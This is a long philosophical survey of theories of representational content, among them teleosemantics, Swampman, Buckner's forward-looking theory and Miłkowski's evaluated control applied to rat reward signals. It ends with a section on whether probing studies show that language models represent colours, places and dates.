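*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more general contrast between what causes a state (upstream) and how the system uses it (downstream). Neander explains content by what is upstream. Millikan rejects the common reading that she explains it only by what is downstream, and her later work gives a larger role to what produces the state.

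Neither Neander nor Millikan thinks the frog's signal means *fly*, the content people often assume. Fodor asked how a history of selection could rule that content out. Suppose all the small, dark, moving things around the frog are flies, and all flies there are small, dark and moving. Snapping at one is then exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so we can describe the frog's function either way. Neander can reply that the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to whether an insect is a fly, and Millikan can reply that being a fly isn't what made an insect food for the frog. But Manolo Martínez defends something like *fly*, because a natural kind explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value occur together. Nicholas Agar prefers *small, dark, moving frog food*, which includes every property that mattered to selection.

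Millikan's version has trouble with conditions that the frog can't detect. A frog benefits little from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so the signal seems as if it should mean *uninfected food with no crow about*. Millikan replies that the visual system would then need to respond to something that carried information about infections and crows, and nothing available to it does. This reply makes the signal's meaning depend partly on the visual system that produces it. It may also fail to rule out *uninfected food* as the meaning, since a moving speck carries some information about uninfected food if most flies are healthy.

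The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to press a related objection. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly approach a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag among them. On Neander's theory, the state means *red*, which is the more natural interpretation. Millikan accepts her theory's result and points out that animals must be able to represent properties that don't affect their senses. For example, a tortoise can see something as food, although nutritional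 value is invisible.

Millikan has a point about the tortoise, but Neander's theory covers only perception, so she can leave it to another theory to explain how an animal thinks of something as food. Neander also argues that vision scientists explain vision in terms of the surface features an animal picks up first. Neander's position seems stronger for the frog's visual signal.

These philosophers agree about the frog's evolution, so the history alone can't settle which of their answers is right. Each answer also depends on a view about which part of the history matters. Egan could take this as evidence that they are offering different glosses. But as with the moth's A2 cell, some cases are errors on every reading, such as a damaged frog's attempt to eat its own leg. The frog's response to the pellet is an error on every reading except Neander's. The philosopher Karl Bergman compares this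 kind of indeterminacy to vagueness, and thinks we can accept it in frogs without expecting it in human beliefs.

### Shea's task functions

Shea starts with what the whole system achieves and builds up to content in three steps, rather than dividing the system into producers and consumers.

The system must produce some outcome *robustly*, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Shea's example is a mountain chickadee that can start from various places, in various conditions, and find food it has hidden. A constantly shaking ball might reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but it doesn't qualify because it isn't sensitive to any input.

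Something must also have *stabilised* the outcome, so that the system produces it now partly because of what the same kind of outcome did before. Shea allows three stabilising processes:

- Natural selection. Chickadees that found their hidden food left more descendants.
- Persistence. Food the bird found last week has kept it alive to look for more today.
- Learning from feedback. A child who claps and sees her parent smile becomes more likely to clap again.

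He lists these processes separately because a general formula would also cover things that have no task, such as a small stone that stays on a river bed because it holds a larger stone in place above it. The three processes usually work together, as they do in the chickadee, but not always. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a new function through learning, even though pressing the lever doesn't help it survive or reproduce.

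An outcome that is both robust and stabilised is a *task function*. (Deliberate design can replace stabilisation, but then the function depends on a designer's thoughts, so it can't explain original content.)

The last step is to find the relation between internal states and the world that explains how the system performs its task. This may be a correspondence that the system exploits, like the one between a rat's internal map and its surroundings, or a correlation. A state F carries correlational information about a condition G if P(G | F) ≠ P(G). Almost any state carries such information about many conditions, but content depends only on the correlations that directly explain success at the task.

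Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line. Suppose a charger is 10 metres from the start. A register r normally matches the machine's distance from the start in metres. The machine subtracts r from a stored number t to get δ = t − r, and δ drives the wheels. At first t changes at random, but when the machine happens to reach the charger, charging fixes t at 10. From then on, if the machine is at 4 metres, δ = 10 − 4 = 6, so it drives forward until it reaches the charger, where δ = 0. If somebody pushes it back, it returns. Reaching the charger has become a task function through learning.

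Suppose a fault makes r read 3 too high. The machine stops when r is 10, but it is only 7 metres from the start, so it can't charge. The register wrongly represented the distance as 10 metres. It represents distance rather than the voltage in the distance sensor because only its match with distance explains how the machine reached the charger on the days when it succeeded. The register may still match the voltage perfectly, but the same voltage in the wrong place would have stopped the machine short of the charger.

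Critics often complain that teleosemantics confuses accuracy with usefulness. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and benefits because it runs faster. Shea's theory implies that such a state would normally mean *30 feet*, because that is the distance at which running at that speed helped. Shea asks what else could make it mean *20 feet*. If the creature also used the state to throw stones, and they landed at 20 feet, this second use could give the state a different content that conflicts with the first. Without something like this, it isn't clear that the creature has made a mistake. Shea's theory still allows accuracy and success to differ in other ways, such as when a power cut stops a machine from charging even though its internal state is accurate.

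### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by a chance collision of particles and is a perfect physical duplicate of him. Swampman makes the same sounds as Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no functions, and he has no belief that could be true or false when he says that it is raining.

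Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman would have no beliefs. One reply is that their intuition comes from habit. Everything in nature that is as intricately organised as an eye has a history of selection, so we assign functions without thinking about history, and go wrong when there is none. Millikan and Neander also compare content to water. Being H₂O is what makes something water, so nothing else could have been water, even though in 1700 that would have seemed possible. Likewise, if having a certain history is what makes a state a belief, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible, however easily we imagine him.

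The comparison shows that an intuition can be wrong, but we accept the chemistry of water because it explains so much. Teleosemantics would need similar explanatory success to be accepted. Papineau instead thinks that Swampman might well have beliefs, but that teleosemantics is only a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world. The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't claim that content consists in something while allowing content to exist without it.

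Swampman is an even harder case for teleosemantics if he is conscious. If it seems to him that something red is in front of him, he already seems to be in a state that can be right or wrong. A teleosemanticist has to deny either that he is conscious or that consciousness gives him such states, and both positions have defenders.

Shea's theory makes the problem smaller, because persistence and learning don't require ancestors. Landau and Keren likewise allow functions to come from learning and stabilisation as well as from evolution. On Shea's view, Swampman has no contents when he appears, but soon acquires some as he eats, moves about and learns. Shea thinks this is the right result, and illustrates it with two imaginary swamp macaques. One reaches accurately for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. He argues that nothing makes one of them right and the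 other wrong in their first moment. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and strengthened its habit, so its reaching can now be correct or incorrect.

That seems doubtful if the second monkey expects to feel a grape in its hand and registers that it doesn't. On Miłkowski's theory, the monkey could detect its error on its first reach.

### Buckner's forward-looking theory

We could try to avoid the Swampman problem by defining functions by future benefits instead of past ones. Shea objects that there would then be too many functions, because almost any behaviour would help an animal in some circumstances. Shea also argues that a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why an animal behaves as it does now.

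Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also looks to the future, but he bases content on what an animal would learn from its mistakes rather than on what would benefit it. He thinks Dretske's reliance on past learning creates a dilemma. If a state must correlate perfectly with its content during learning, then learners never make mistakes, which is unrealistic. If a weaker correlation is enough, the disjunction problem returns.

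When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities did not limit her word, or the state behind it, to cats. But she was very likely to learn the difference. On Buckner's theory, a state's content is the property that the state would probably come to indicate better in the animal's environment if error-correction changed it. The girl's state therefore already meant *cat*, and she was wrong about the tiger.

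An animal can correct its errors without representing where its learning will end. Suppose it mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers because it has associated them with ducks before. When the decoy stays silent, the animal registers a mismatch and may give more weight to quacking in future. Each correction uses only the animal's current expectations and input. Corrections can be bad, but bad ones lead to further errors, so they tend not to last.

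Buckner's main model is a simulated network, based on the hippocampus, that predicts its next input. Prediction errors make the network represent patterns that lead to different outcomes less similarly, as when the psychologist William James learned to tell claret from Burgundy. Because the network has too few internal units to store every pattern separately, it also comes to represent patterns that lead to the same outcome more similarly.

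Buckner thinks that ravens do something similar. In a 2016 experiment with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber, ravens learned to look through a peephole and steal food that they had seen an experimenter hide. Later they hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven could see them, although there was no other raven whose gaze they could follow. Buckner concludes that they represented *seeing*, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze, even before they learned about the peephole. The result suggests that they could connect a new cue with being seen, though some sceptics remain unconvinced. But it shows what their states meant beforehand only if we already accept that future learning determines present content.

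The theory covers only animals that can learn in this way. Buckner assumes that a frog will keep snapping at pellets forever, whatever happens. On this theory, the frog therefore has no forward-looking content, although he allows that natural selection may give it a simpler kind of content.

### The objection from dispositions

The girl would learn a *disposition*, a property that shows itself only in certain conditions. Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that dispositions can't replace history. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve if we drop it in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve in standard conditions. A knight in armour, however, isn't vulnerable. So to assess a disposition, we have to decide which actual circumstances to hold fixed and which to replace with standard ones.

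Suppose a state represents something only if the system would change the state whenever it failed to match. If we hold the actual circumstances fixed, a blindfold would remove the content of someone's visual states, since she could no longer see anything that would correct them. But people can hallucinate in the dark, so visual states can have content even then. If we instead assume standard conditions, with good light and healthy eyes connected to a healthy brain, we need to know what makes these conditions standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that they are the conditions the system was selected to work in. On that answer, content depends on history again, and the Swampman objection still applies.

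He directs the argument at the philosophers Timothy Schroeder, Bence Nanay and Mark Bauer, and doesn't mention Buckner. But he extends it to any theory of content that relies on dispositions of particular representations, or of the systems that produce or use them, if those dispositions need suitable surroundings to manifest. Buckner's theory seems to be one of these. Suppose a drug stops the girl's brain from learning for an hour. If her actual condition counts, her state stops meaning *cat* until the drug wears off. Buckner's definition avoids this by requiring error-correction that functions properly, but then something has to determine what proper functioning is, and selection is the obvious candidate.

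Buckner can accept this more easily than the theorists Hundertmark criticizes, because he still gives history a role. In his model, evolution and simpler learning have already shaped the inputs to the predictive network. He could say that history determines what counts as proper learning, while future learning determines what each state means. The environment is a harder problem for him. If the girl moved to a place where experience would lead her to group cats and tigers together, the content of her state might change on the day she arrived, before she had learned anything there.

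### How these theories differ from evaluated control

Teleosemantics allows errors that the system could never detect. If a frog snaps at a pellet and nothing in the frog can detect the mistake, Millikan still counts its signal as false, whereas on Miłkowski's theory the signal isn't a representation. The second swamp macaque can check its first reach, so the state guiding that reach can be a representation on Miłkowski's theory. On Millikan's it can't, because the macaque has no history that could make the reach a mistake.

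Buckner agrees with Miłkowski that the animal must be able to detect its errors, but also requires it to be disposed to change the representation so that the error becomes less likely. A stick in water, for example, still looks bent after touch has shown that it is straight. Detecting this error is enough for Miłkowski, but Buckner holds that the visual state has forward-looking content only if detecting such errors would tend to make it more accurate.

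They also differ over what determines a state's content. In Miłkowski's theory, content depends on the characteristics that the system currently ascribes to its target. If the girl expects a kitty only to have fur, whiskers and a tail, the tiger meets her expectations, and it's hard to say what she got wrong. In Buckner's theory, she is already wrong, because of a distinction she hasn't yet learned to make. But Hundertmark's question applies to Miłkowski's theory too, because a system's ability to check its states is also a disposition, and a blindfold can interfere with checking as easily as with learning.

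## Whether comparing internal states amounts to checking a claim about the world

When the rat found no food at the end of the left arm, its brain compared an expected reward of 0.8 with a received reward of 0. Both quantities were states of the rat, and the comparison did not include the empty food well itself. Miłkowski nevertheless holds that the comparison showed the expectation was false. If he is right, an animal can check a claim about a maze by comparing two of its brain states. Otherwise, evaluated control explains only how an animal registers that two of its states differ.

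### Discrepancy and error

A discrepancy between two states isn't always an error about something. Suppose Miłkowski's robot, which checks its raw data with an error-detecting code, stores distances to a wall in metres. Each is stored as seven binary digits plus an extra digit that keeps the number of 1s even. The wall is 5 metres away, but dirt on the sensor produces a reading of 3, which the robot stores as 0000011 followed by 0. There are two 1s, so the reading passes the check although it is false. Once the sensor is clean, the robot gets a reading of 5 and stores it as 0000101 followed by 0, but interference flips the last digit. There are now three 1s, so the reading fails the check although its first seven digits give the correct distance.

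We can explain everything the code does without mentioning the wall, so the robot doesn't meet Miłkowski's requirement that the explanation mention a target.

Now suppose the robot also has a bumper, and uses its distance readings to predict when it will touch the wall. After a reading of 3, it rolls forward 3 metres, the bumper doesn't move, and the robot increases its estimate. To explain why this correction improves the robot's later predictions, we have to mention the wall, because the wall's position determines when the bumper moves. *Situated Neural Representations* describes this kind of connection more fully, as one where a system learns to produce a state in response to a particular target, then uses the state to predict what the target will do and to guide behaviour towards it. On Piccinini's view, a neural state's content consists in its power to do these things.

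The robot still compares only two of its own states, the prediction and the state of its bumper. If the bumper is broken, the robot may touch the wall when it predicted and still register a mismatch. But people's checks are fallible in the same way. Someone who opens the fridge to look for milk compares her belief with a visual state, and bad light may mislead her. We still say that she checked whether there was milk, so a comparison between internal states can be a check on the world. But we say this because we already take her belief to be about milk. The doubt about the rat is whether, before the comparison took place, anything made its expectation an expectation about food.

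### Whether the account assumes what it should explain

Miłkowski describes his mechanisms from the start as referring to targets and evaluating information about them, so one could object that he assumes the satisfaction conditions he should be explaining. He replies that any explanation has to begin by describing what it will explain. In the explanation itself, he mentions only physical parts that compare vehicles.

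Miłkowski compares these parts to a procedure for checking logical proofs. A proof-checking program responds only to the shapes of symbols. Given the line "p and q", it accepts "p" as the next line, and whenever "p and q" is true, "p" is true too. Truth therefore depends systematically on those shapes, even though rich logical systems contain truths that no such procedure can decide. Miłkowski thinks it would be silly to deny that either proof procedures or the rat's comparisons have anything to do with truth.

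But the program's rule works whatever "p" means. It is as reliable for "the well contains chocolate" as for "Mars has two moons", and nothing in the program determines which of these "p" stands for. The analogy shows that a physical process can conform to the satisfaction conditions symbols already have, but it doesn't show that such a process can give symbols satisfaction conditions. Something else has to connect the rat's expectation with food. The causal route from the food to the tongue to the reward signal is an obvious candidate, but it has several stages, so the expectation could be that there will be food, that there will be a sweet taste, or that a certain signal will reach the striatum.

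An experiment could help decide between these. Suppose the food is in place, but an experimenter has numbed the rat's tongue. If the rat lowers its expectation just as it would after finding an empty well, an expectation about taste explains its behaviour equally well. If it relies on sight and smell and discounts the missing taste, it is treating taste as evidence of something else, and its expectation is more likely to be about food. Miłkowski draws a similar distinction among perceptual constancies, such as our ability to see a person as the same size while her image on the retina shrinks. Some may only track how fast a stimulus changes, while others combine several kinds of input and may involve a real check for errors.

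### Whether content makes a causal difference

In 2013, Hutto argued that the content of a representation makes no causal difference, because only its form or other properties of the vehicle do. Miłkowski grants, for the sake of argument, that this is true of computers. We can explain how words appeared on his screen by describing the hardware and software, without knowing whether his sentences are true. But his keyboard could have produced any string of letters, and to explain why it produced meaningful English, we have to mention his knowledge of English and what he wanted to say. We also have to mention these to explain why he corrects his typing mistakes.

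Since Hutto accepts that people who use language have thoughts with content, the example doesn't show that rats have any, but it does show that a complete explanation in terms of vehicles can leave a further fact to explain. One such fact is when the rat revises its expectation. It lowers the expectation if it expects food and finds none, raises it if it expects none and finds some, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To predict whether the rat will revise its expectation, we need to know both what it expects and what is in the well.

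Single cells show the same pattern. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about a paper by Shea with the same title, describes recordings that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. Monkeys had learned that a cue, such as a flash of light, preceded a squirt of juice by about a second. Certain dopamine neurons (midbrain cells that release dopamine) fired more after the cue and didn't react to the juice. If the juice came without the cue, they fired more after the juice arrived. If the cue came without the juice, their firing dropped when the juice was due. No stimulus arrived at that moment, so the drop must have depended on an expectation as well as on the missing juice.

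A critic can accept all this and still describe the comparison as one vehicle affecting another. Shea reports Egan's objection that his theory leaves content with nothing to explain, and Egan could say the same about Miłkowski's. Shea thinks that the vehicles alone explain some behaviour, such as the effects of a brain lesion, but that misrepresentation explains certain failures, such as the trouble that delusions cause in people's lives. Miłkowski keeps content because it helps us discover what a neural pathway is for and understand why brains have error-correcting pathways.

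A pathway that reduced mismatches between expectations and food would be useful whether or not we called the mismatches false. In *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, Piekarski (2017) argues that the brain's predictions are representations, and that they have satisfaction conditions because they take part in reducing prediction error. But he concedes to Hutto that this isn't enough to answer the Hard Problem of Content.

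To answer it, we would have to distinguish a true expectation from a successful action, and show that the animal's behaviour depends on the difference. Suppose the food is in the well, but under a glass lid. The rat's expectation is true, but the rat can't eat. If it works at the lid, and goes to the other arm only when the well is empty, it is responding to whether the food is there and not just to whether it got any. If it abandons the arm in both cases, we have reason to say only that its action failed.

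### Whether the evaluator needs evaluating

To avoid a regress in which every evaluator needs another evaluator, Miłkowski denies that the rat's error signal represents anything.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (in print in 2014), argues that comparing internal states does amount to checking a claim about the world. He thinks the error signal is a *metarepresentation*, a representation of the content of another representation. His test is fairly strict, since a state's correctness must depend on the content of the representation it is about. The blog post illustrates this with a price tag. Saying that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer describes only its form, while saying that the price is lower than last week describes its content. According to Shea, the error signal's descriptive content is that the reward the animal expects on average from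 an action differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. Its directive content is that the expectation should go up or down in proportion.

Shea doesn't require representations to be open to evaluation by the system, so his claim doesn't start a regress. The regress is a reason to deny content to error signals only if we already accept Miłkowski's requirement. Denying them content is also counterintuitive. Suppose a drug suppresses a rat's dopamine neurons just as the rat finds exactly the food it expected. The rat lowers an expectation that was correct, and the next day it turns the wrong way. We would naturally say that the error signal was wrong, but Miłkowski has to say that the signal malfunctioned, as a sticky valve might, and that only the new expectation is false.

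Shea can't defend his claim just by pointing out that error signals correlate with mistaken expectations. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, argue that theories of content based on statistical dependence can't tell whether a state represents another representation or is merely caused by one. When you see a red object moving, one state in your visual system represents the motion and helps cause a later state that represents both the colour and the motion. The object affects the later state through the earlier one, so we should expect the later state to correlate at least as well with the earlier state as with the object. A theory based only on these correlations could then imply that you were representing your own visual system.

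The brain uses the error signal to change the expectation that produced it, by an amount that depends on the discrepancy, and this is better evidence for Shea. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* similarly takes the signal in a model-free system to indicate that a single estimate of expected reward is inaccurate.

Suppose a rat tracked whether its corrections improved its later expectations, and learned to give less weight to unreliable error signals. Those signals would have content even by Miłkowski's standard, and the regress would stop at whatever mechanism tracked the improvement. Researchers could look for this ability. If rats lack it, the remaining disagreement is about whether content requires evaluation at all, and recordings of dopamine neurons can't settle that.

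### The dark room

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the brain's basic task is to minimise prediction error of every kind. The *dark room problem* for this view is to explain why animals don't look for a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. In Miłkowski's version, an animal predicts that it will die of thirst if it doesn't drink. As long as it remains thirsty, as predicted, there is no error to correct, so nothing makes it look for water.

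Real rats do look for water. Miłkowski attributes this to the biological significance of reward signals, which bear directly on the animal's well-being. He makes the same point to critics who think comparing an expectation with an input is only syntactic. The comparison takes place in a living animal that is learning to find chocolate, and its reward signals indicate whether it acted appropriately.

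But an action can be appropriate even if the expectation behind it was false. Suppose the rat expects chocolate and finds cheese it likes just as much. The reward is as large as expected, so the reward prediction error is zero. The brain may have other ways to detect the rat's mistake about the chocolate. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* reports that the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons in rats carried information about which sensory event the animal had mispredicted. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman propose that dopamine signals errors in sensory predictions as well as in predictions of reward. A rat with such signals could register that the chocolate was missing even though it was no worse off. Its expectation would be false whether or not the missing chocolate affected its well-being.

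Biological significance may also bring selected functions back into the theory. The usual explanation for why rats find sugar rewarding is that ancestral rats that looked for energy-rich food left more descendants. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx uses *nativism* for the view that rewards are signals from innate reinforcers, such as food and sex. He contrasts it with the view that reward consists in achieving goals an individual has acquired, such as truth or her children's well-being. If nativism is right, selection determines what counts as a reward, and if goals are acquired, learning presumably plays a large part. Teleosemantic theories rely on histories of both selection and learning.

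Miłkowski could instead define significance by what keeps the animal alive now. He would then have to explain what a rat gets wrong when an experimenter replaces its sugar with a sweetener that tastes the same but provides no energy. The reward signal may be as large as usual, so we can't tell from the rat's own check whether it expected sweetness or nourishment. A history of selection could settle the question in favour of nourishment, as it does for the frog in Millikan's theory. But if Miłkowski relies on that history, the swamp macaque that reached 15 degrees too far to the right no longer detects an error on its first reach, because it has no history of selection to give its signals significance.

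He can still count the macaque as mistaken if he gives biological significance a smaller role. It would then explain why animals act on their expectations and correct them, but not what makes those expectations true or false. We could test whether his theory can do without significance by considering a robot whose reward signal has no connection to its survival. If the robot's expectations can still be false, the theory doesn't need biological significance to explain content. If they can't, the theory depends on facts about living things that the comparison doesn't provide.

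### What a failed prediction shows

When the rat finds the food well empty, it can't tell from that alone which of its internal states was wrong, if any. Somebody may have removed the food for good, in which case the value the rat assigns to turning left is too high. The rat may be relying on the map of another box. Or both the map and the value may be right, and the rat was just unlucky. The physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar argument in 1906 that a prediction tested in a scientific experiment follows from several assumptions taken together, so its failure doesn't show which of them is false.

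Bad luck is a particular problem for the idea that the empty well falsified the expectation. Suppose the left well contains a full reward on 80 per cent of runs. An expectation of 0.8 is then exactly right as an average, but every run produces an error. The error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when there is food and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 when there isn't, and over many runs it averages

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.

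An expectation of this kind is accurate if its errors cancel out over time. Shea describes it as being about the average reward delivered, so one empty well doesn't make it false. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rat would still lower its expectation from 0.8 to 0.4, replacing a correct expectation with an incorrect one.

More runs can make bad luck an unlikely explanation. Suppose that, to begin with, there is a 90 per cent chance that the arm is stocked as usual, a 5 per cent chance that somebody has removed the food for good, and a 5 per cent chance that the rat is in another box, where the left well is always empty. If the arm is stocked as usual and the runs are independent, the probability of three empty wells in a row is 0.2³ = 0.008. On either of the other explanations, it is 1. After three empty wells, the probability that the arm is stocked as usual is therefore

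(0.9 × 0.008) / (0.9 × 0.008 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.07.

The other two explanations now have a probability of about 0.47 each. These probabilities will stay equal however many more times the rat finds the well empty, because the well is certain to be empty under either explanation. To tell them apart, the rat needs a different kind of evidence, such as a landmark that is present in only one of the boxes.

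A related difficulty is working out which parts of a system deserve the credit or blame for a result, which engineers and neuroscientists call the *structural credit assignment problem*. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* reports that recorded electrical brain activity reflected several prediction errors, often at the same time, based on different representations of the task. If a rat could compute separate errors for two maps, it could discard the map whose predictions were worse.

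How much we can learn about content from evaluation therefore depends on how finely the animal distinguishes its errors. If everything feeds into one error signal, the signal shows at most that something went wrong, and the fault could be in the map or the value. We would have better reason to assign them separate contents if the rat changed its map when a landmark was missing, changed the value after many empty wells, and changed very little after one empty well. Experimenters could vary the landmarks, the amount of food and the probability of food separately to see what the rat revises. *The Road Not Taken* reports activity that didn't distinguish one reward site from another, so that activity couldn't support all these distinctions by itself.

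### Descriptions and commands

Miłkowski's theory starts with states that change what an animal is ready to do, so these states could be read as commands rather than descriptions. Commands and descriptions have different satisfaction conditions. Suppose one state of the rat means *there is food on the left* and another means *go left*. If the rat goes left and finds nothing, it has fulfilled the command, but the description is false. If a closed gate stops the rat, the command is unfulfilled, although the description may be true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) follows Millikan in calling a state with both kinds of content a *pushmi-pullyu* representation. If the rat's expectation is one, evaluating it involves checking both whether the rat went left and whether there was food there, and a closed gate should lead to a different correction than an empty food well does.

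Ward argues that only some of the states that shape behaviour are commands. On her account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to some outcome and could do so through different behaviours. For example, a state of the premotor cortex may make a monkey grasp an object with different fingers or from a different starting position, depending on the object and where its hand is. The contribution is *specific* if fine changes to the state produce fine changes in the outcome. This excludes the states of the cerebellum that keep someone balanced while she throws a ball, which contribute to the throw but don't represent throwing. A reliable effect isn't enough either, because the state must be able to bring about the outcome through different behaviours. A heart distributes oxygen only by pumping blood, so its contractions are triggers rather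 than commands. Ward says the same about the arms of the Watt governor, which can open the valve only by moving one set of linked parts.

A state that always produced the same movement at the junction would therefore be a trigger. A state would represent reaching the left arm if it would also make the rat swim there when the maze was flooded and take a detour when the gate was closed. The maze doesn't have to flood, because Ward requires only that the state could bring about the outcome in these other ways.

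This test depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these are two behaviours, perhaps the heart issues commands after all. Ward suggests two replies and sees drawbacks in both. We could distinguish behaviours according to the purposes of an explanation, but then whether a state is a representation would also depend on those purposes, as Egan might expect. Or we could count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, but this may be circular.

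Ward's account also raises a doubt about Shea's claim that the error signal contains an instruction. If a drop in dopamine can lower an expectation only by weakening certain connections between cells, the drop is a trigger and doesn't represent a command to revise. The drop would be a better candidate for an instruction if it could lead the brain to remove the discrepancy in several ways, for example by lowering a value, switching to another map or making the rat look again. Research on what the signal does in the brain could show which is the case.

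According to Ward, several other philosophers connect commands with behaviour in the opposite way. Following David Lewis's 1969 work, they treat a signal as a command if its receiver always responds in the same way, and as a description if the response varies with the situation. She replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. A constant response can't be what makes it a representation, because blood responds just as constantly to the heart's pumping, which isn't a representation.

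We could learn more about the rat's state by changing what the rat wants. If the state that used to send the rat left for chocolate also helps it turn right for water when it is thirsty, the state behaves like a description of where the chocolate and water are. A cached value for turning left is closer to a command, although by Ward's test it may only be a trigger.

### Combining correspondence with evaluation

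In his 2015 paper, Miłkowski says that evaluated control, not structural similarity, constitutes content. In *Correspondence Is Information*, he instead explains accuracy in terms of correspondence. One way to reconcile the two papers is to say that correspondence determines whether a state is accurate, and evaluation makes its accuracy matter to the system.

This would help with failed predictions. An empty well may not show whether the map or the value was wrong, but the map still matches the maze to some degree, and the value is still some distance from the average reward. Each could be accurate or inaccurate even if the rat had only one error signal for both.

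However, correspondence can't determine accuracy until something determines what the map should correspond to. Suppose the rat is in box B but is relying on its map of box A. The map corresponds better to A, so if the best match determined the target, the rat would have made no mistake. B is the target, as on Lee and Calder's account, because the rat is using the map there. Which place each cell is paired with also depends partly on use. If activity in a cell leads the rat to the end of the left arm, and input from there confirms or corrects the rat's expectation, that is a reason to pair the cell with that place rather than another that would make the map look more accurate.

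It would be better to say that the way the map controls behaviour helps to determine its target and which of its parts stand for which places. Correspondence then determines how accurate the map is, and evaluation lets the rat find out. On this view, the map can have content without being evaluated. Suppose researchers disabled whatever evaluates the map in a rat that had already learned box A, and then put the rat in box B. If it kept going to the wrong corner, the obvious explanation would be that its map was wrong about B. But if content requires evaluated control, the map has no satisfaction conditions and can't be wrong, because nothing in the rat can now evaluate it. Miłkowski could reply that the map keeps its content because the rat's brain evaluated it in the past, or has the function of doing so, but he would then be relying on the rat's history as well as on what its brain can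 now compare.

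## Whether language models use the world-like structures found inside them

To find out whether the map in a rat's brain guides its behaviour, researchers have to record from the living brain and disable parts of it. It should be easier to find out what an artificial neural network's internal states do, because researchers can record every activation vector and change any number in it. They have found structures inside language models that resemble colours, places, dates and board positions. These resemblances alone don't show that the models represent those things, because a model might not use the structures. For example, the hues of a brain's neurons could happen to match the heights of trees without the match having any effect on what the brain does.

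Suppose a model's vectors for European cities line up from south to north along some direction. A researcher could show that she can work out a city's latitude from its vector, that later layers of the network respond to differences along this direction, and that the model does well because the order of the vectors matches the order of the cities on the globe. None of these findings guarantees the next. The later layers might not use the direction at all. Or they might use it only to complete sentences about winter. In that case, the model does well because the order matches how cold the cities are, and it matches latitude only because northern cities tend to be colder.

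Williams asks about the last two findings separately. His *causal sensitivity* question is whether the network's processing responds to the internal structure, and his *success relevance* question is whether the network's success depends on how closely that structure corresponds to something outside the network. The network exploits a correspondence only if the answer to both questions is yes.

### What a probe can show

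A probe is a small model that predicts a property from an activation vector h. The simplest kind is linear, which means that it predicts a weighted sum, such as

latitude ≈ w · h + b.

Researchers choose the weights w and the offset b using cities whose latitudes they know, then test the probe on other cities. The test matters because activation vectors are long. If each vector has 1,000 numbers and only 500 cities are used for fitting, a linear probe can almost always fit their latitudes perfectly, but it could fit random numbers just as well. Of these two probes, only the one fitted to latitudes could predict values for new cities better than chance.

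Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes success on new cases the test for the first of three criteria for representation. *Information* requires a network's activation vectors to carry information about a property, *Use* requires the network to use that information to perform its task, and *Misrepresentation* requires that a vector could get the property wrong. If Z is the property, the information that the vectors carry about it is

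I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

which is how much our uncertainty about Z falls once we know the vector. A probe's average loss on new cases is, in expectation, at least H(Z | h), so a good probe sets a minimum for I(Z; h). For example, if half of all sentences have a singular subject, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that predicts singular or plural with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

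Abdou and colleagues (2021) studied colour terms in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models that had learned only from text. As Williams describes the study, they gave the models prompts containing words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the resulting vectors with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional scheme meant to place colours close together if they look alike to people. They found a modest but statistically significant match using each of two methods of comparison, so terms for similar colours tended to produce similar vectors.

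Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a similar 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activation vectors of Llama-2 models. The results held for different kinds of places, such as cities and landmarks, and for differently worded prompts. Some individual units encoded coordinates in space or time. The probe's predictions for places left out of its training data formed a recognisable map of the world.

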